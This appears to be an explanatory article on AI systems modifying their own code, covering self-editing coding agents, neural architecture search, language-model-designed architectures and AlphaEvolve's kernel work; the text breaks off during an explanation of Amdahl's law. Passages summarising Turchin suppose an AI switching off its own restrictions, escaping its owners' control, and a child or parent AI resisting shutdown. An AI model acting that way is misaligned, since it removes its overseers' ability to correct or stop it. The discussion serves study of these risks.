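# How AI systems rewrite their own code: architecture search, debugging and writing new modules

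## What it means for an AI system to rewrite its own code

In artificial intelligence, self-modification is a lasting change that a system makes to its own code, design or learned parameters, or to those of its successor. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design a better machine still. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the hypothesis of runaway machine improvement back to him. Decades later, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defined "recursive self-improvement" as self-improvement that increases a system's capacity to improve.

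Modest forms of self-modification have existed for a long time. Some computer viruses rewrite their own instructions to get past detection software, as the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy notes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), but this doesn't make them better at anything. Plenty of ordinary software tunes its own settings. Yampolskiy could not find a working program that kept getting better at improving itself. Language models that write code have since made self-improvement a practical question. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), Zhou, Hu and colleagues collected 108 methods by which programs that write software also update themselves, two from 2023 and 75 from 2026.

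### The parts of a system, and which of them are code

A present-day AI system is built around a neural network, usually a large language model. The network's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that it learns in training and computes with afterwards. Its architecture is the arrangement of its layers and connections, which engineers set before training starts. The training code is the program that feeds the network examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights. This program relies on kernels, which are small, heavily used routines that each carry out one calculation on a chip.

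A language model alone only turns text into more text. To have it carry out tasks, developers wrap it in a scaffold, an ordinary program that gives the model its prompts, tools, memory and working routine. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent (a system that takes actions and doesn't just answer) as a pair, *A* = (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold. The scaffold contains subprograms, named pieces of code that the system can call again later. Developers also call them modules, tools or skills.

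Training code, scaffold and subprograms are code in the ordinary sense, meaning text in a programming language that a person can read and could have typed. The architecture is more or less code too, since engineers write it as a program, sometimes only a few hundred lines long, though it describes the shape of a network rather than a procedure for a task. Weights differ because no programmer typed them, and reading them reveals little about what changing any one of them would do. Prompts are an intermediate case because they are written in plain English but stored in files next to the code, and a system can edit them the same way.

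A model can edit its scaffold directly, like any programmer with access to the files, but it normally has to change its weights through training. As Ren and colleagues describe it, the model acts, its actions produce examples or judgements, and a training procedure turns those into new weights. Scaffold edits are quick and easy to undo, whereas new weights take a lot of computing and can alter behaviour everywhere at once. This difference probably explains much of why research has focused less on weights. Of the 108 methods that Zhou and colleagues counted, 51 mainly change resources such as memory, skills and tools, 43 change the control structure around the model, and only 14 change the weights.

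### Turchin's three routes and his guesses

*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) lists ten kinds of code rewriting, three of which describe most of what systems now do. A program can choose a network design to suit a task, as in Turchin's example of PathNet, from the AI company DeepMind. It can optimise and debug code by making it faster, spreading it over more processors and finding mistakes, and it can write new modules and subprograms. The other seven kinds are more drastic, ranging from switching off its own restrictions to coding a new AI from scratch.

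Turchin estimated how much some of these might increase a system's power. He thought optimisation and debugging might double it, and writing subprograms might multiply it by 10. Rewriting the core, the constantly running part that carries out the system's main way of thinking, might multiply it by 100, though he placed that at a much later stage, after an AI has escaped its owners' control. He gave no figure for network design.

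He called these numbers "guestimates", which is fair because even the unit is imprecise. A system being ten times better means, roughly, that it wins a fixed game at odds of ten to one. He could draw on the history of computing for hardware and learning, but he wrote that gains from rewriting code were much harder to estimate. Multiplying all his guesses for an early-stage AI gave him about 10³³, which he warned against reading as a prediction.

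Later experiments don't settle the matter, because the measured gain depends heavily on the test. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) let an agent edit its own scaffold for 15 rounds. Its success rate rose from 17% to a best of 53% on 50 repair tasks from real software projects, but only from 65% to a best of 71% on 50 competition-style programming puzzles, and neither result can be converted into Turchin's unit.

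He overestimated how hard it would be for a system to write subprograms. He expected this to need something close to a complete general intelligence, since the system would have to understand coding, its own goals and much else. But the 2025 agent wrote itself useful tools using language models that were far from general in that sense.

### Propose, copy, measure, keep

Suppose a coding agent starts with one tool for running commands and another for reading or overwriting whole files. To correct one line in a 3,000-line file, the model has to read and rewrite all 3,000 lines. The agent finds this waste in the logs of its past work and writes a viewer that shows only the lines the agent requests.

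The agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gave its own file tool the ability to show selected lines. The agent that Robeyns and colleagues built could at first only overwrite whole files, but it soon wrote itself tools for editing a range of lines.

Almost every system that changes itself gets there by the same loop. Some part of the system proposes a change. A program applies the change to a copy. An evaluator, meaning the tests or measurements that decide the matter, scores the result. The system then keeps the new version or goes back to the old one. Zhou and colleagues write the last step as an equation, where *A* is the agent at round *t* and the tilde marks a version that is still only a proposal:

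$$A_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \tilde{A}_{t+1} & \text{if the candidate is accepted} \\ A_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

All the interest lies in the word "accepted". Robeyns and colleagues spelled out their criterion as a formula for an agent's usefulness on a task:

$$U = 0.5\,p_{\text{score}} + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{\text{cost}}{\$10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{\text{time}}{300\,\text{s}}\right)\right)$$

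The formula gives half its weight to solving the task correctly, a quarter to low cost and a quarter to speed. If the agent runs out of time, the result drops by half. Suppose the line viewer doesn't help the agent solve any more tasks but cuts the average cost from $2 to $1 and the average time from 130 to 100 seconds. Each saving adds 0.025 to *U*. The total gain of 0.05 is enough to keep the viewer, and it equals the gain from solving ten more tasks in every hundred.

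The loop can also keep versions that perform worse. Robeyns and colleagues store every version with its results in an archive, and the best version so far writes the next one. A bad change does no lasting damage because later rounds don't have to build on it.

### Why a program edits a copy

Turchin argued that a program cannot literally rewrite the code it is running. A running program has a pointer, which marks the instruction the computer is carrying out, and the program may crash if it alters the lines under that pointer. He concluded that it has to edit a copy and then restart, with a way to return to the original if the new version fails.

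*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that edits its own code in memory through monkey patching, which replaces parts of a program as it runs. The agent is named after a theoretical machine that changes itself only once it has proved the change worthwhile. At each step, the language model can read the agent's current code and write replacements, which take effect at the following step. If an operation fails, the agent abandons the current sequence and carries the error message forward. The agent therefore avoids changing an instruction while executing it, as Turchin said it must, but it needs neither a second copy nor a restart.

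Even if crashes were impossible, there would be other reasons to prefer a copy. To find out whether the line viewer helped, someone has to run the agent with and without it, which takes two versions. The agent may also break its own editing tool, and then it can't use that tool to make the repair. Zhang and colleagues address this by discarding any new version that has lost the ability to edit code.

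But a copy that runs is a second system, which for Turchin created the "parent and child" problem. The parent AI builds a child that is meant to be better than itself. It must test whether the child is better, whether it has bugs or might halt, and whether it still holds the parent's values. The parent must be able to switch the child off before the child is able to resist, and it must be willing to switch itself off if the child passes. The child may resist, perhaps with good reason, since it may know that it is the better system. The parent may refuse to shut down. And if the parent made a mistake in the child's goals, it faces every problem with the child that human designers had with the parent.

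In today's experiments, parent and child are folders of files. An outer program runs each in turn and a selection rule picks between them, so there is no struggle for control. But testing the child is already a problem, because the formula above covers only score, cost and time. A child that had lost some other property of its parent would rank just as high as one that had kept it.

### Which changes count

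An agent that repairs a customer's website changes code but does not change itself. Zhou and colleagues distinguish the two because they are often confused in systems whose job is programming. They count an agent as self-evolving only if its experience of coding changes some part of the agent, and the agent keeps that change, uses it in later work, and does that work better as a result. Saving a lesson is not enough, because the agent may never look at it again, or may look at it and do what it would have done anyway.

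*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) adds a scale for such changes, which the line viewer can illustrate. If the agent writes the viewer for one job and loses it when the job ends, the improvement is local. If the viewer stays in the toolbox, the adaptation is persistent. If the agent also rewrites the procedure it uses to generate, test or accept changes, its development is recursive.

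Some cases are hard to classify. Zhou and colleagues classify AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for finding better algorithms, as task solving because it improves the program somebody asked for. But Robeyns and colleagues observe that its results may speed up the training of the language model that AlphaEvolve itself uses. Once the faster code is used to train the next model, solving the task has also changed how a successor is built.

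Recursive self-improvement, the most disputed of these terms, is self-modification in which each gain also makes the system better at finding the next one. Yampolskiy describes it as getting "better at getting better" and gives a compiler as an example that falls short. A compiler translates and speeds up other programs, so it can be run on its own source code. The first pass might make the compiler 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain. The percentages are illustrative, but the reason for the decline is general: a faster compiler applies the same optimizations sooner and has no new ones.

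Turchin thought that subprograms would mostly behave like the compiler, and that writing them would add abilities without giving an AI "recursive power". The line viewer doesn't fit this view well, because it is a simple subprogram that the agent will use the next time it edits its own files. Any tool that makes a coding system better at editing code also makes it better at modifying itself, since the system is made of code.

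Whether that is enough depends on the definition. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) requires that a kept change alter how the next improvement is made, and it treats systems with fixed outer rules for proposing, selecting and evaluating changes as precursors. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires that a successor be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and that this continue down a line of successors. The second test is harder to pass and more relevant to worries about runaway growth.

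Robeyns and colleagues hoped that their agent's gains would compound. Its success rate on the repair tasks was 17% at the start, 47% after nine rounds, 27% after thirteen, and 53% and 51% after the last two. With only 50 tasks, chance can easily move the rate by about seven points in either direction. The agent clearly improved, but these results don't suggest that improving was getting easier.

Even a system that gets better at improving itself might slow down, because the easy improvements tend to be made first. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the threshold for self-amplifying progress at the point where a small gain in an AI's research ability raises research productivity enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of further progress. Below that threshold, AI still speeds up research, but the progress doesn't amplify itself. On this account, the threshold depends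 on the whole research process, and no particular level of intelligence guarantees crossing it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the process can also run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing equipment together, rather than inside one program, provided that the improvements from one round add to the capacity for the next. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) finds that weak loops of this kind already exist, with people still involved, and gives the automatic search for network designs as an example. It leaves open whether such loops would accelerate or fizzle out, and one of its main reasons for doubt is that evaluation methods may not keep up.

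## Neural architecture search: choosing a network's design automatically

In neural architecture search, a program chooses a network's architecture instead of an engineer. Turchin did not estimate how large the gains might be, but ten years of experiments now give a rough idea, and the gains have mostly been modest.

### The parts of a search

Someone must first define the search space, the set of designs the program can choose from. A search method then selects designs to try, and an evaluator scores each one.

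Even a few options per layer produce an enormous number of possible networks. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, built image classifiers out of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across a picture to pick out patterns. For each layer, their program chose a filter height of 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels, a width from the same four numbers, and 24, 36, 48 or 64 filters. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible layers and 64⁶, or about 69 billion, possible stacks of six. The program also chose whether each layer should feed directly into each later one. Six layers form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 ways to connect them, which brings the total to about 2 × 10¹⁵ designs. If each took an hour to train, 800 chips would need about 320 million years to train them all.

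The evaluator usually trains a design and counts its mistakes on validation data, which are examples kept out of training. Because the search picks the design that does best on those examples, the winner's score tends to be slightly too high, so a fair comparison also needs a separate test set. Zoph and Le used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. They trained each design on 45,000 pictures, scored it on 5,000, and saved the remaining 10,000 for testing the winner.

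Full training takes a lot of compute, so most searches compare designs using a less demanding test, such as training a smaller version of the network or training for less time. This works only if the designs rank in roughly the same order as they would after full training.

### Zoph and Le's controller

Zoph and Le wrote each design as a list of choices and trained a second network, the controller, to produce good lists. The controller draws each choice from a set of probabilities, starting with the first layer's filter height, then its width, and so on until the list is complete. A program builds the network the list describes and trains it for 50 passes through the data. The reward *R* is the cube of the network's best validation accuracy over the last five passes. Cubing widens the differences between high accuracies, so 90% and 92% give rewards of 0.729 and 0.779.

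The controller's weights θ then move in this direction:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_{\theta}\log P(a_t \mid a_{1:t-1};\theta)\,(R_k-b)$$

Here *m* is the number of designs in a batch and *T* is the number of choices in each design. *P* is the probability the controller gave to choice *a_t* after making the earlier ones, and *b* is a running average of past rewards. If *b* is 0.75, the 92% design's reward is 0.029 above average, so its choices become more likely. The 90% design's reward is 0.021 below average, so its choices become less likely. The formula gives every choice in a design the same credit, including bad choices in a good design. The controller needs many samples to distinguish good choices from bad ones, which is one reason the method takes so much computation.

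Zoph and Le trained 12,800 designs for image-recognition networks on 800 GPUs, the chips that do most neural network training. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that this took two weeks. The best network had an error rate of 3.65%, against 3.74% for a similar hand-designed network and 3.46% for the best hand-designed network in the comparison. People did a fair amount of the work behind this result. They chose where to put two of the layers that shrink the image, and after the search they added 40 filters to every layer, which lowered the error rate from 4.47% to 3.65%.

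The same method also designed a recurrent cell, the repeated unit in a network that reads text one word at a time. The new cell cut perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, from 66.0 to 62.4 on a standard text collection. Zoph and Le found that the controller designed better cells than random search did.

*Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), the follow-up work, made the problem smaller by having the controller design two small cells on CIFAR-10, which takes about 50 choices. Engineers then stack copies of the cells into a network of whatever size they need.

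### Evolution

In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018), Real, Aggarwal, Huang and Le searched a nearly identical space of cells without a controller. Their program starts by training and scoring 100 random designs. In each round, it draws 25 designs at random from this population and copies the best one with a single random change, such as replacing an operation in the cell or changing an operation's input. It then trains and scores the copy, adds it to the population and removes the oldest design, regardless of its score.

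Removing the oldest design instead of the worst limits the effect of lucky scores. Training is partly random, so an ordinary design sometimes scores well by chance. If the program removed the worst design, a lucky one could stay in the population indefinitely and keep producing copies. When the program removes the oldest, a design's line continues only if its copies also score well in their own training runs.

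This search trained about 20,000 designs on 450 GPUs over seven days, or 3,150 GPU-days. An enlarged version of the winning design set a record on ImageNet, a much harder collection with 1,000 classes, by classifying 83.9% of test pictures correctly. The best small version had an error rate of 2.55% on CIFAR-10.

### DARTS

The controller and the evolutionary program both get a single number out of each training run. DARTS, short for differentiable architecture search, gets much more. Liu, Simonyan and Yang, who published it in 2018, put every candidate operation into the network at once and gave each one an adjustable share of the output:

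$$\bar{o}(x)=\sum_{o}\frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o'}\exp(\alpha_{o'})}\,o(x)$$

Suppose there are three candidate operations for one connection. If their α values are 1, 0 and 0, the first contributes 58% of the output and the others 21% each. If the first value rises to 3, that operation's share rises to 91%. Because the shares vary continuously with the α values, the gradient methods that train ordinary weights can also adjust these values to choose an operation.

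The search now has two sets of numbers to find, the weights *w* and the shares α, and one problem sits inside the other:

$$\min_{\alpha}\; L_{\text{val}}(w^*(\alpha),\alpha)\quad\text{where}\quad w^*(\alpha)=\arg\min_{w} L_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha)$$

The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training, which finds the weights that give a particular mixture of operations the lowest error on the training data. The outer problem is to find the mixture whose trained weights have the lowest error on the validation data. If both levels used the same data, the search would favour whichever operations were best at memorising it.

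Solved exactly, this would mean training the network to the end after every slight change in α. DARTS takes a shortcut and looks only one training step ahead. It adjusts α along the gradient

$$\nabla_{\alpha}\,L_{\text{val}}\big(w-\xi\,\nabla_{w}L_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha),\,\alpha\big)$$

where ξ is the size of that step. It then holds α fixed, takes one real training step on *w*, and repeats the two moves until the search ends. At that point the program keeps the operations with the largest shares, deletes the others and trains what is left from scratch.

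The whole DARTS search took about four GPU-days and gave an average error of 2.76% on CIFAR-10, close to what evolution had reached with several hundred times as much computation. Its weak point is the deletion at the end, which produces a different network from the mixture that was trained. Zela and colleagues showed in 2019 that DARTS can fill its cells with shortcuts that copy their input unchanged. These shortcuts help the mixture train quickly, but the network that remains after the deletion performs poorly.

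### The controls

The DARTS paper reports that the best of 24 random designs from its own search space had an error rate of 3.29%. The paper's search method lowered that by only about half a percentage point.

Li and Talwalkar compared random search with DARTS in their 2019 paper *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*. Like DARTS, their method trained one set of weights for many designs to share, but it picked a design at random for each training step. They then scored a batch of random designs with the shared weights and retrained the best. Its average error was 2.85%, against 2.76% for DARTS, a gap about as large as the variation between repeated runs of either method. On text, random search did slightly better, with a perplexity of 55.5 against 55.7. They also complained that most published searches left out the code and random seeds needed to repeat them exactly.

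Yang, Esperança and Carlucci then compared eight search methods on five image datasets in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*. They compared each method's results with the average for random designs from the same search space, trained with the same recipe, and many methods barely did better. The recipe covers everything about training other than the design, including how long training lasts, how fast the weights change, and tricks such as blanking out a patch of each picture so that the network can't rely on one detail. About 200 random designs from the DARTS space averaged 97% accuracy, and most were within a few tenths of a percentage point of each other. Changing the recipe could move accuracy by around three points.

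When a paper introduced both a new search method and a better training recipe, its gains could easily be credited to the wrong one. Random designs did well because experts had built the search space from parts they knew to work, so they had done most of the designing before the search began.

That finding comes mainly from image collections that researchers had worked on for years. A good design can improve results more on less familiar problems. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) found this on 17 tasks, ranging from heart recordings to predicting chess results. In its system, a language model writes a complete network as code and improves it over several rounds. The model then divides the network into slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each, and the system searches the combinations using Real and colleagues' evolutionary method. The system had the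 best result on 11 of the tasks. On one task that uses images projected onto a sphere, the error rate was 67% for the expert design, 45% for the language model's network and 39% after the evolutionary search.

The language model made fast progress and then stalled, and conventional search could usually find further improvements. Jeong and colleagues controlled separately for the training recipe and attribute most of their gains to the network designs. However, their main comparisons use one run per task, so the small differences are weak evidence.

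### Language models as designers

A language model can search for architectures without a fixed list of options, because it can write any design that code can express. *Examples of AI Improving AI* (Woodside, 2023) lists an early example, an architecture search with GPT-4 from April 2023.

The best-known attempt is ASI-Arch, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. It looks for better forms of linear attention. A standard language model compares every word with every earlier word, so a text twice as long takes about four times the work. Linear attention instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, so doubling the length only doubles the work. ASI-Arch started from DeltaNet, a design by human researchers that corrects the summary when a prediction based on it is wrong.

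One language model agent in ASI-Arch reads notes on earlier attempts and on about 100 papers, then writes a new design and a justification for it. A second agent trains the design and repairs the code if it crashes, and a third writes down what the result suggests. Each design's score gives equal weight to its prediction error, its performance on benchmark questions, and a language model's rating of qualities such as novelty and elegance. The program throws out any design whose error is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because an error that low probably means the network has access to the words it is supposed to predict.

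In 1,773 experiments, 1,350 tiny designs beat DeltaNet by this measure. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of them at a larger size and counted 105 as state of the art. They then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters (weights). The best averaged 52.01 on 14 benchmarks, 0.97 points above DeltaNet. The count of 1,350 is a little uncertain, because a later paper from the same group, *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026), gives it as the number of designs the system generated and does not say that all of them beat DeltaNet.

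The first version of the paper was titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, after the program that beat the world's best Go players. An online review titled *ASI-ARCH* described the paper's tone as "pure hype" but praised the engineering, and other readers suspected that the winners were just lucky. The published results give that suspicion some support. The five finalists gained an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks that had guided the search but only 0.29 on six new ones. Gated DeltaNet, which people designed to improve on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below it, so gaps of this size may not be good evidence of which design is better.

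The finalists also process text 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet in training and use 42% to 99% more memory. Every design trained on the same amount of text, so the new ones used more computing time to reach their scores. Some of their advantage would probably disappear if every design had the same computing time.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, took a simpler approach with autoresearch in March 2026. An agent edits one file containing a small language model and its training code, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model's predictions of unseen text improve. In about two days the agent tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that an analyst had named the method "the Karpathy Loop" and that some critics saw little new in it.

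Karpathy measured the benefit on nanochat, his project for training small language models cheaply. Its main metric is how long eight GPUs take to train a model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on 22 tests. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the agent's changes cut this time by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Most of the saving came from training on about 8% less text.

Luck also affects these scores, and Karpathy is unusually open about it in his notes. Before the agent's changes, he ran the same training seven times. The scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three fell short of GPT-2's 0.2565. Five runs with the changes averaged 0.269, above the best of the earlier seven, so this gain looks real.

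It is less clear that autoresearch invents designs, because many of its edits adjust hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) examined this in 10,469 experiments that two language model agents ran to predict car crashes from dashboard video. The agents found a combination of components that no person had proposed. After 50 trials their score was 0.985 out of 1, and random search, as in 2019, was not far behind at 0.965.

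METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, the record fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes in 77 steps. Four of those steps were credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. METR rated none of the four as a deep idea, but it rated most recent human entries much the same way. Shallow or moderate changes accounted for about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup. One agent found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings for months, which no human contributor had noticed.

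Agents have improved a lot since then. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) gave the problem to 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. Each copy had a background in a different field, such as signal filtering, and its own notes on past attempts. Over 80 rounds, the team trained and tested 63 designs at 150 million parameters. Designs that needed more computing to process the same text were trained on less of it, so that all designs used the same total amount of computing. This avoids the main weakness of the ASI-Arch comparison.

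The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, improves on GDN2, a recent human design. GDN2 stores information from the text it has processed in a matrix, a grid of numbers that it uses differently for each word. The new design adds a list of numbers that provides the same background information for every word. When a prediction is wrong, the model updates the list first, then adjusts the matrix to correct the remaining error. One agent proposed the list and two others refined it. A fourth moved the list's update first after seeing that an earlier version, which updated the matrix first, had made retrieval worse.

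The team's organisation seemed to matter. On a scale where GDN2 scores 0, the full team's best design scored 1.04, compared with 0.54 for a team whose members didn't have different backgrounds and 0.56 for one without private notes. But Liu and colleagues ran each kind of team only once, so chance may explain part of the difference.

### Whether gains on small models hold at larger scale

All these searches test small networks because testing large ones costs too much. Commercial language models are hundreds or thousands of times larger, so a design that helps only small networks is of little use in them.

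Liu and colleagues retrained their winner and GDN2 at 1.3 billion parameters. It was still ahead on every kind of test, but by different amounts:

| Change from GDN2 | 150 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 3.1% lower | 1.9% lower |
| Perplexity on passages from novels | 4.4% lower | 1.6% lower |
| Common-sense questions | 0.3 points worse | 1.9 points better |
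| Finding a planted fact in a text | 4.0 points better | 0.4 points better |

Most of the advantage in finding planted facts disappeared. During the search, a quick version of the same test had shown an even larger advantage of 21 points. The agents chose designs partly by their scores on that quick version, so some of that gain may be overfitting to the tests.

The autoresearch changes carried over from a 12-layer model to a 24-layer one, but not every setting does. Karpathy had earlier tuned the batch size, the amount of text a model processes between weight updates, on a 12-layer model. He then found that a 26-layer model did better with twice that size.

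Small experiments may not reveal which design is better at all. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At that size, starting from different random weights can change a benchmark score by 2 to 4 points. ASI-Arch's best design was ahead by 0.97 points, averaged over 14 benchmarks, after training on less than a sixth as much text. The average varies less than a single benchmark score, but the margin is still small.

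In a further part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) tested the effect of more training by training 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. The largest runs cost about $100,000 each. Differences that the smaller experiments had hidden became measurable. Canon layers, a simple addition that mixes each word's data with that of the three words before it, reduced the training text needed to reach a given score by about 30%.

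The results cast doubt on searches that keep elaborating on DeltaNet. With Canon layers, the simplest form of linear attention performed as well as a version of Gated DeltaNet. Allen-Zhu suggests that the more complicated design may do little beyond mixing neighbouring words. Some linear models also matched standard ones on the usual benchmarks but could not reliably find a birth year in a text of 500 tokens. A search guided only by those benchmarks would have missed this weakness.

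Still, small experiments can predict the results of large ones if the tests are good. Allen-Zhu developed Canon layers by testing models with fewer than 100 million parameters on artificial tasks, such as following a chain of links from one item to the next. Each task tests a single skill, which makes differences between designs easier to see than they would be with ordinary text. Such tasks seem a more promising guide for an automatic search than average scores on standard benchmarks.

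### How far this is self-modification

In most of these cases, a program designs another network but does not change itself. For example, Zoph and Le's controller was a recurrent network built from a standard cell called the LSTM, and it designed a cell that modelled text better than the LSTM. They tried the new cell in Google's translation system, where it helped a little, but they did not rebuild the controller with it.

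DARTS comes closer in one respect, since the network's design changes while the network trains. But ordinary code makes those changes by a fixed rule, which the search does not affect. Among the language model agents, GPT-6 Astra found a better design for a much smaller model, but its own architecture did not change. The review of ASI-Arch made the same point about that system, which "won't wake up tomorrow and write a better ASI-ARCH."

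In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) built a system that modifies its own scaffold but not the underlying language model. One agent writes programs that solve optimisation problems, and a second agent rewrites both that agent's instructions and its own. The new instructions shape how the agents work in later rounds.

Architecture search becomes self-modification if a model finds a design and a developer uses it to build that model's successor. Developers already adopt people's inventions in this way. METR notes that the Muon optimizer, a rule for updating weights that a contestant invented for the speed contest, later helped to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese language models. There are no reports of developers using ASI-Arch's designs or Context-First DeltaNet like this.

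## Speeding up the code that trains a model: AlphaEvolve and the AI CUDA Engineer

Judging a new network design is slow and noisy, because someone has to train the network first. It is much easier to judge a new kernel, a small routine that does one calculation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices. An evaluator can run the old and new kernels on the same input, compare the outputs and time both. If the old kernel takes 10 milliseconds and the new one takes 5, the speedup is 2x.

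METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) roughly estimates that well-tuned kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year worldwide. METR also guesses that a leading AI company spends about five engineer-years tuning the code that runs each new model design.

The evaluator has to accept small differences when it compares outputs, because they rarely match exactly. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last few digits. KernelBench, the standard collection of kernel-writing tasks, accepted any output within 0.01 of the right answer when METR used it. If every number in the right answer lies between −0.01 and 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass. METR removed the tasks with outputs this small.

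### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025 as a general system for improving programs, and improving kernels is one of its uses. According to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the user must supply a starting program, which can be crude, and mark the parts that the system may change. The user must also supply an evaluation function that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores.

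AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle, typically thousands of times. It picks a parent program from a database, along with a few other past programs for inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. A Gemini model proposes an edit by quoting the lines to replace and writing new ones. Ordinary code makes the edit, the evaluator scores the result, and promising programs go into the database. AlphaEvolve used two Gemini models in 2025, a fast one that produced many ideas and a more capable one that occasionally produced better ones.

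The evaluator can test programs in stages. A small test quickly rules out broken programs, and only those that do well go on to tests that need more computing, so AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing on one promising candidate.

The database borrows from two older methods to keep its programs varied. If the system always picked the highest scorer as the parent, it would soon be making small variations on one idea. The first method, MAP-Elites, sorts programs into groups by traits and keeps the best program in each group. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to encryption code, gives program length and complexity as examples of such traits. A long program with an unusual approach can then stay in the database even if a short one scores higher. The second method divides the programs into "islands" that evolve mostly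 apart, so the descendants of one early success can't fill the whole database.

Novikov and colleagues tested whether this evolution helps by turning it off on two mathematical problems. The results were clearly worse when the model saw the same starting program every time instead of its own best attempts. On one of the problems, they also tried using only a small language model, and this made the results worse too.

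### The kernel that trains Gemini

This kernel multiplies large matrices, which is a big part of training any language model. A chip has a small, fast memory next to its arithmetic units and a large, slow memory further away. Big matrices don't fit in the fast memory, so the kernel cuts them into rectangular tiles and works on a few at a time. Suppose both matrices have 4,096 rows and columns. With square tiles 64 numbers wide, the chip fetches each number from slow memory 64 times. Tiles 128 wide reduce that to 32 times, but each takes up four times as much fast memory. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip, and what else is using the fast memory.

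Engineers used to choose tile sizes in one of two ways. They could have a program try many sizes for each matrix shape, and repeat the search whenever the shapes changed. Or they could write a heuristic, a short piece of code that uses rules of thumb to pick a tile size for each shape, which took a lot of expert work. AlphaEvolve rewrote the heuristic. Novikov and colleagues collected the matrix shapes that Google's teams were using, let AlphaEvolve measure running times on half of them, and kept the other half to test whether the new heuristic worked on other shapes.

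The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new heuristic than with the one Google's experts had designed, and the change cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Google now uses the heuristic in production. The search took days. Novikov and colleagues say engineers would have needed several months, while Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says weeks.

AlphaEvolve found another improvement in Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Machines often run out of memory while they still have spare processor time, or the other way round, and the leftover capacity is wasted. AlphaEvolve wrote a formula of a few lines that ranks machines for each job. In simulation, it did better than the existing formula on recent workloads that were not used in the search, so Google rolled it out to all its data centres. Measurements after the rollout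 matched the simulation and showed that the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

Google has since widened its use of AlphaEvolve. According to Feedbagel's *AlphaEvolve*, a summary of a later Google post, the system is now a core part of the company's infrastructure and has helped design the next generation of TPUs, Google's own AI chips. It also found better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, in two days instead of months. Signal and Syntax (2026) reports results from May 2026 outside model training, such as 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants. Google Cloud offered the system to a limited group of outside customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025), and Google made it generally available in July 2026.

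### Why 23% became 1%

The gap between these two figures follows from Amdahl's law, a rule that engineers named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a part of a program takes up a share *p* of the running time, and someone makes that part *s* times faster, then

$$\text{overall speedup}=\frac{1}{(1-p)+\dfrac{p}{s}}$$

The bottom of the fraction is the new running time as a share of the old one. The untouched part still takes 1 − *p*, and the improved part now takes *p*/*s*. The share of time saved is therefore *p*(1 − 1/*s*).

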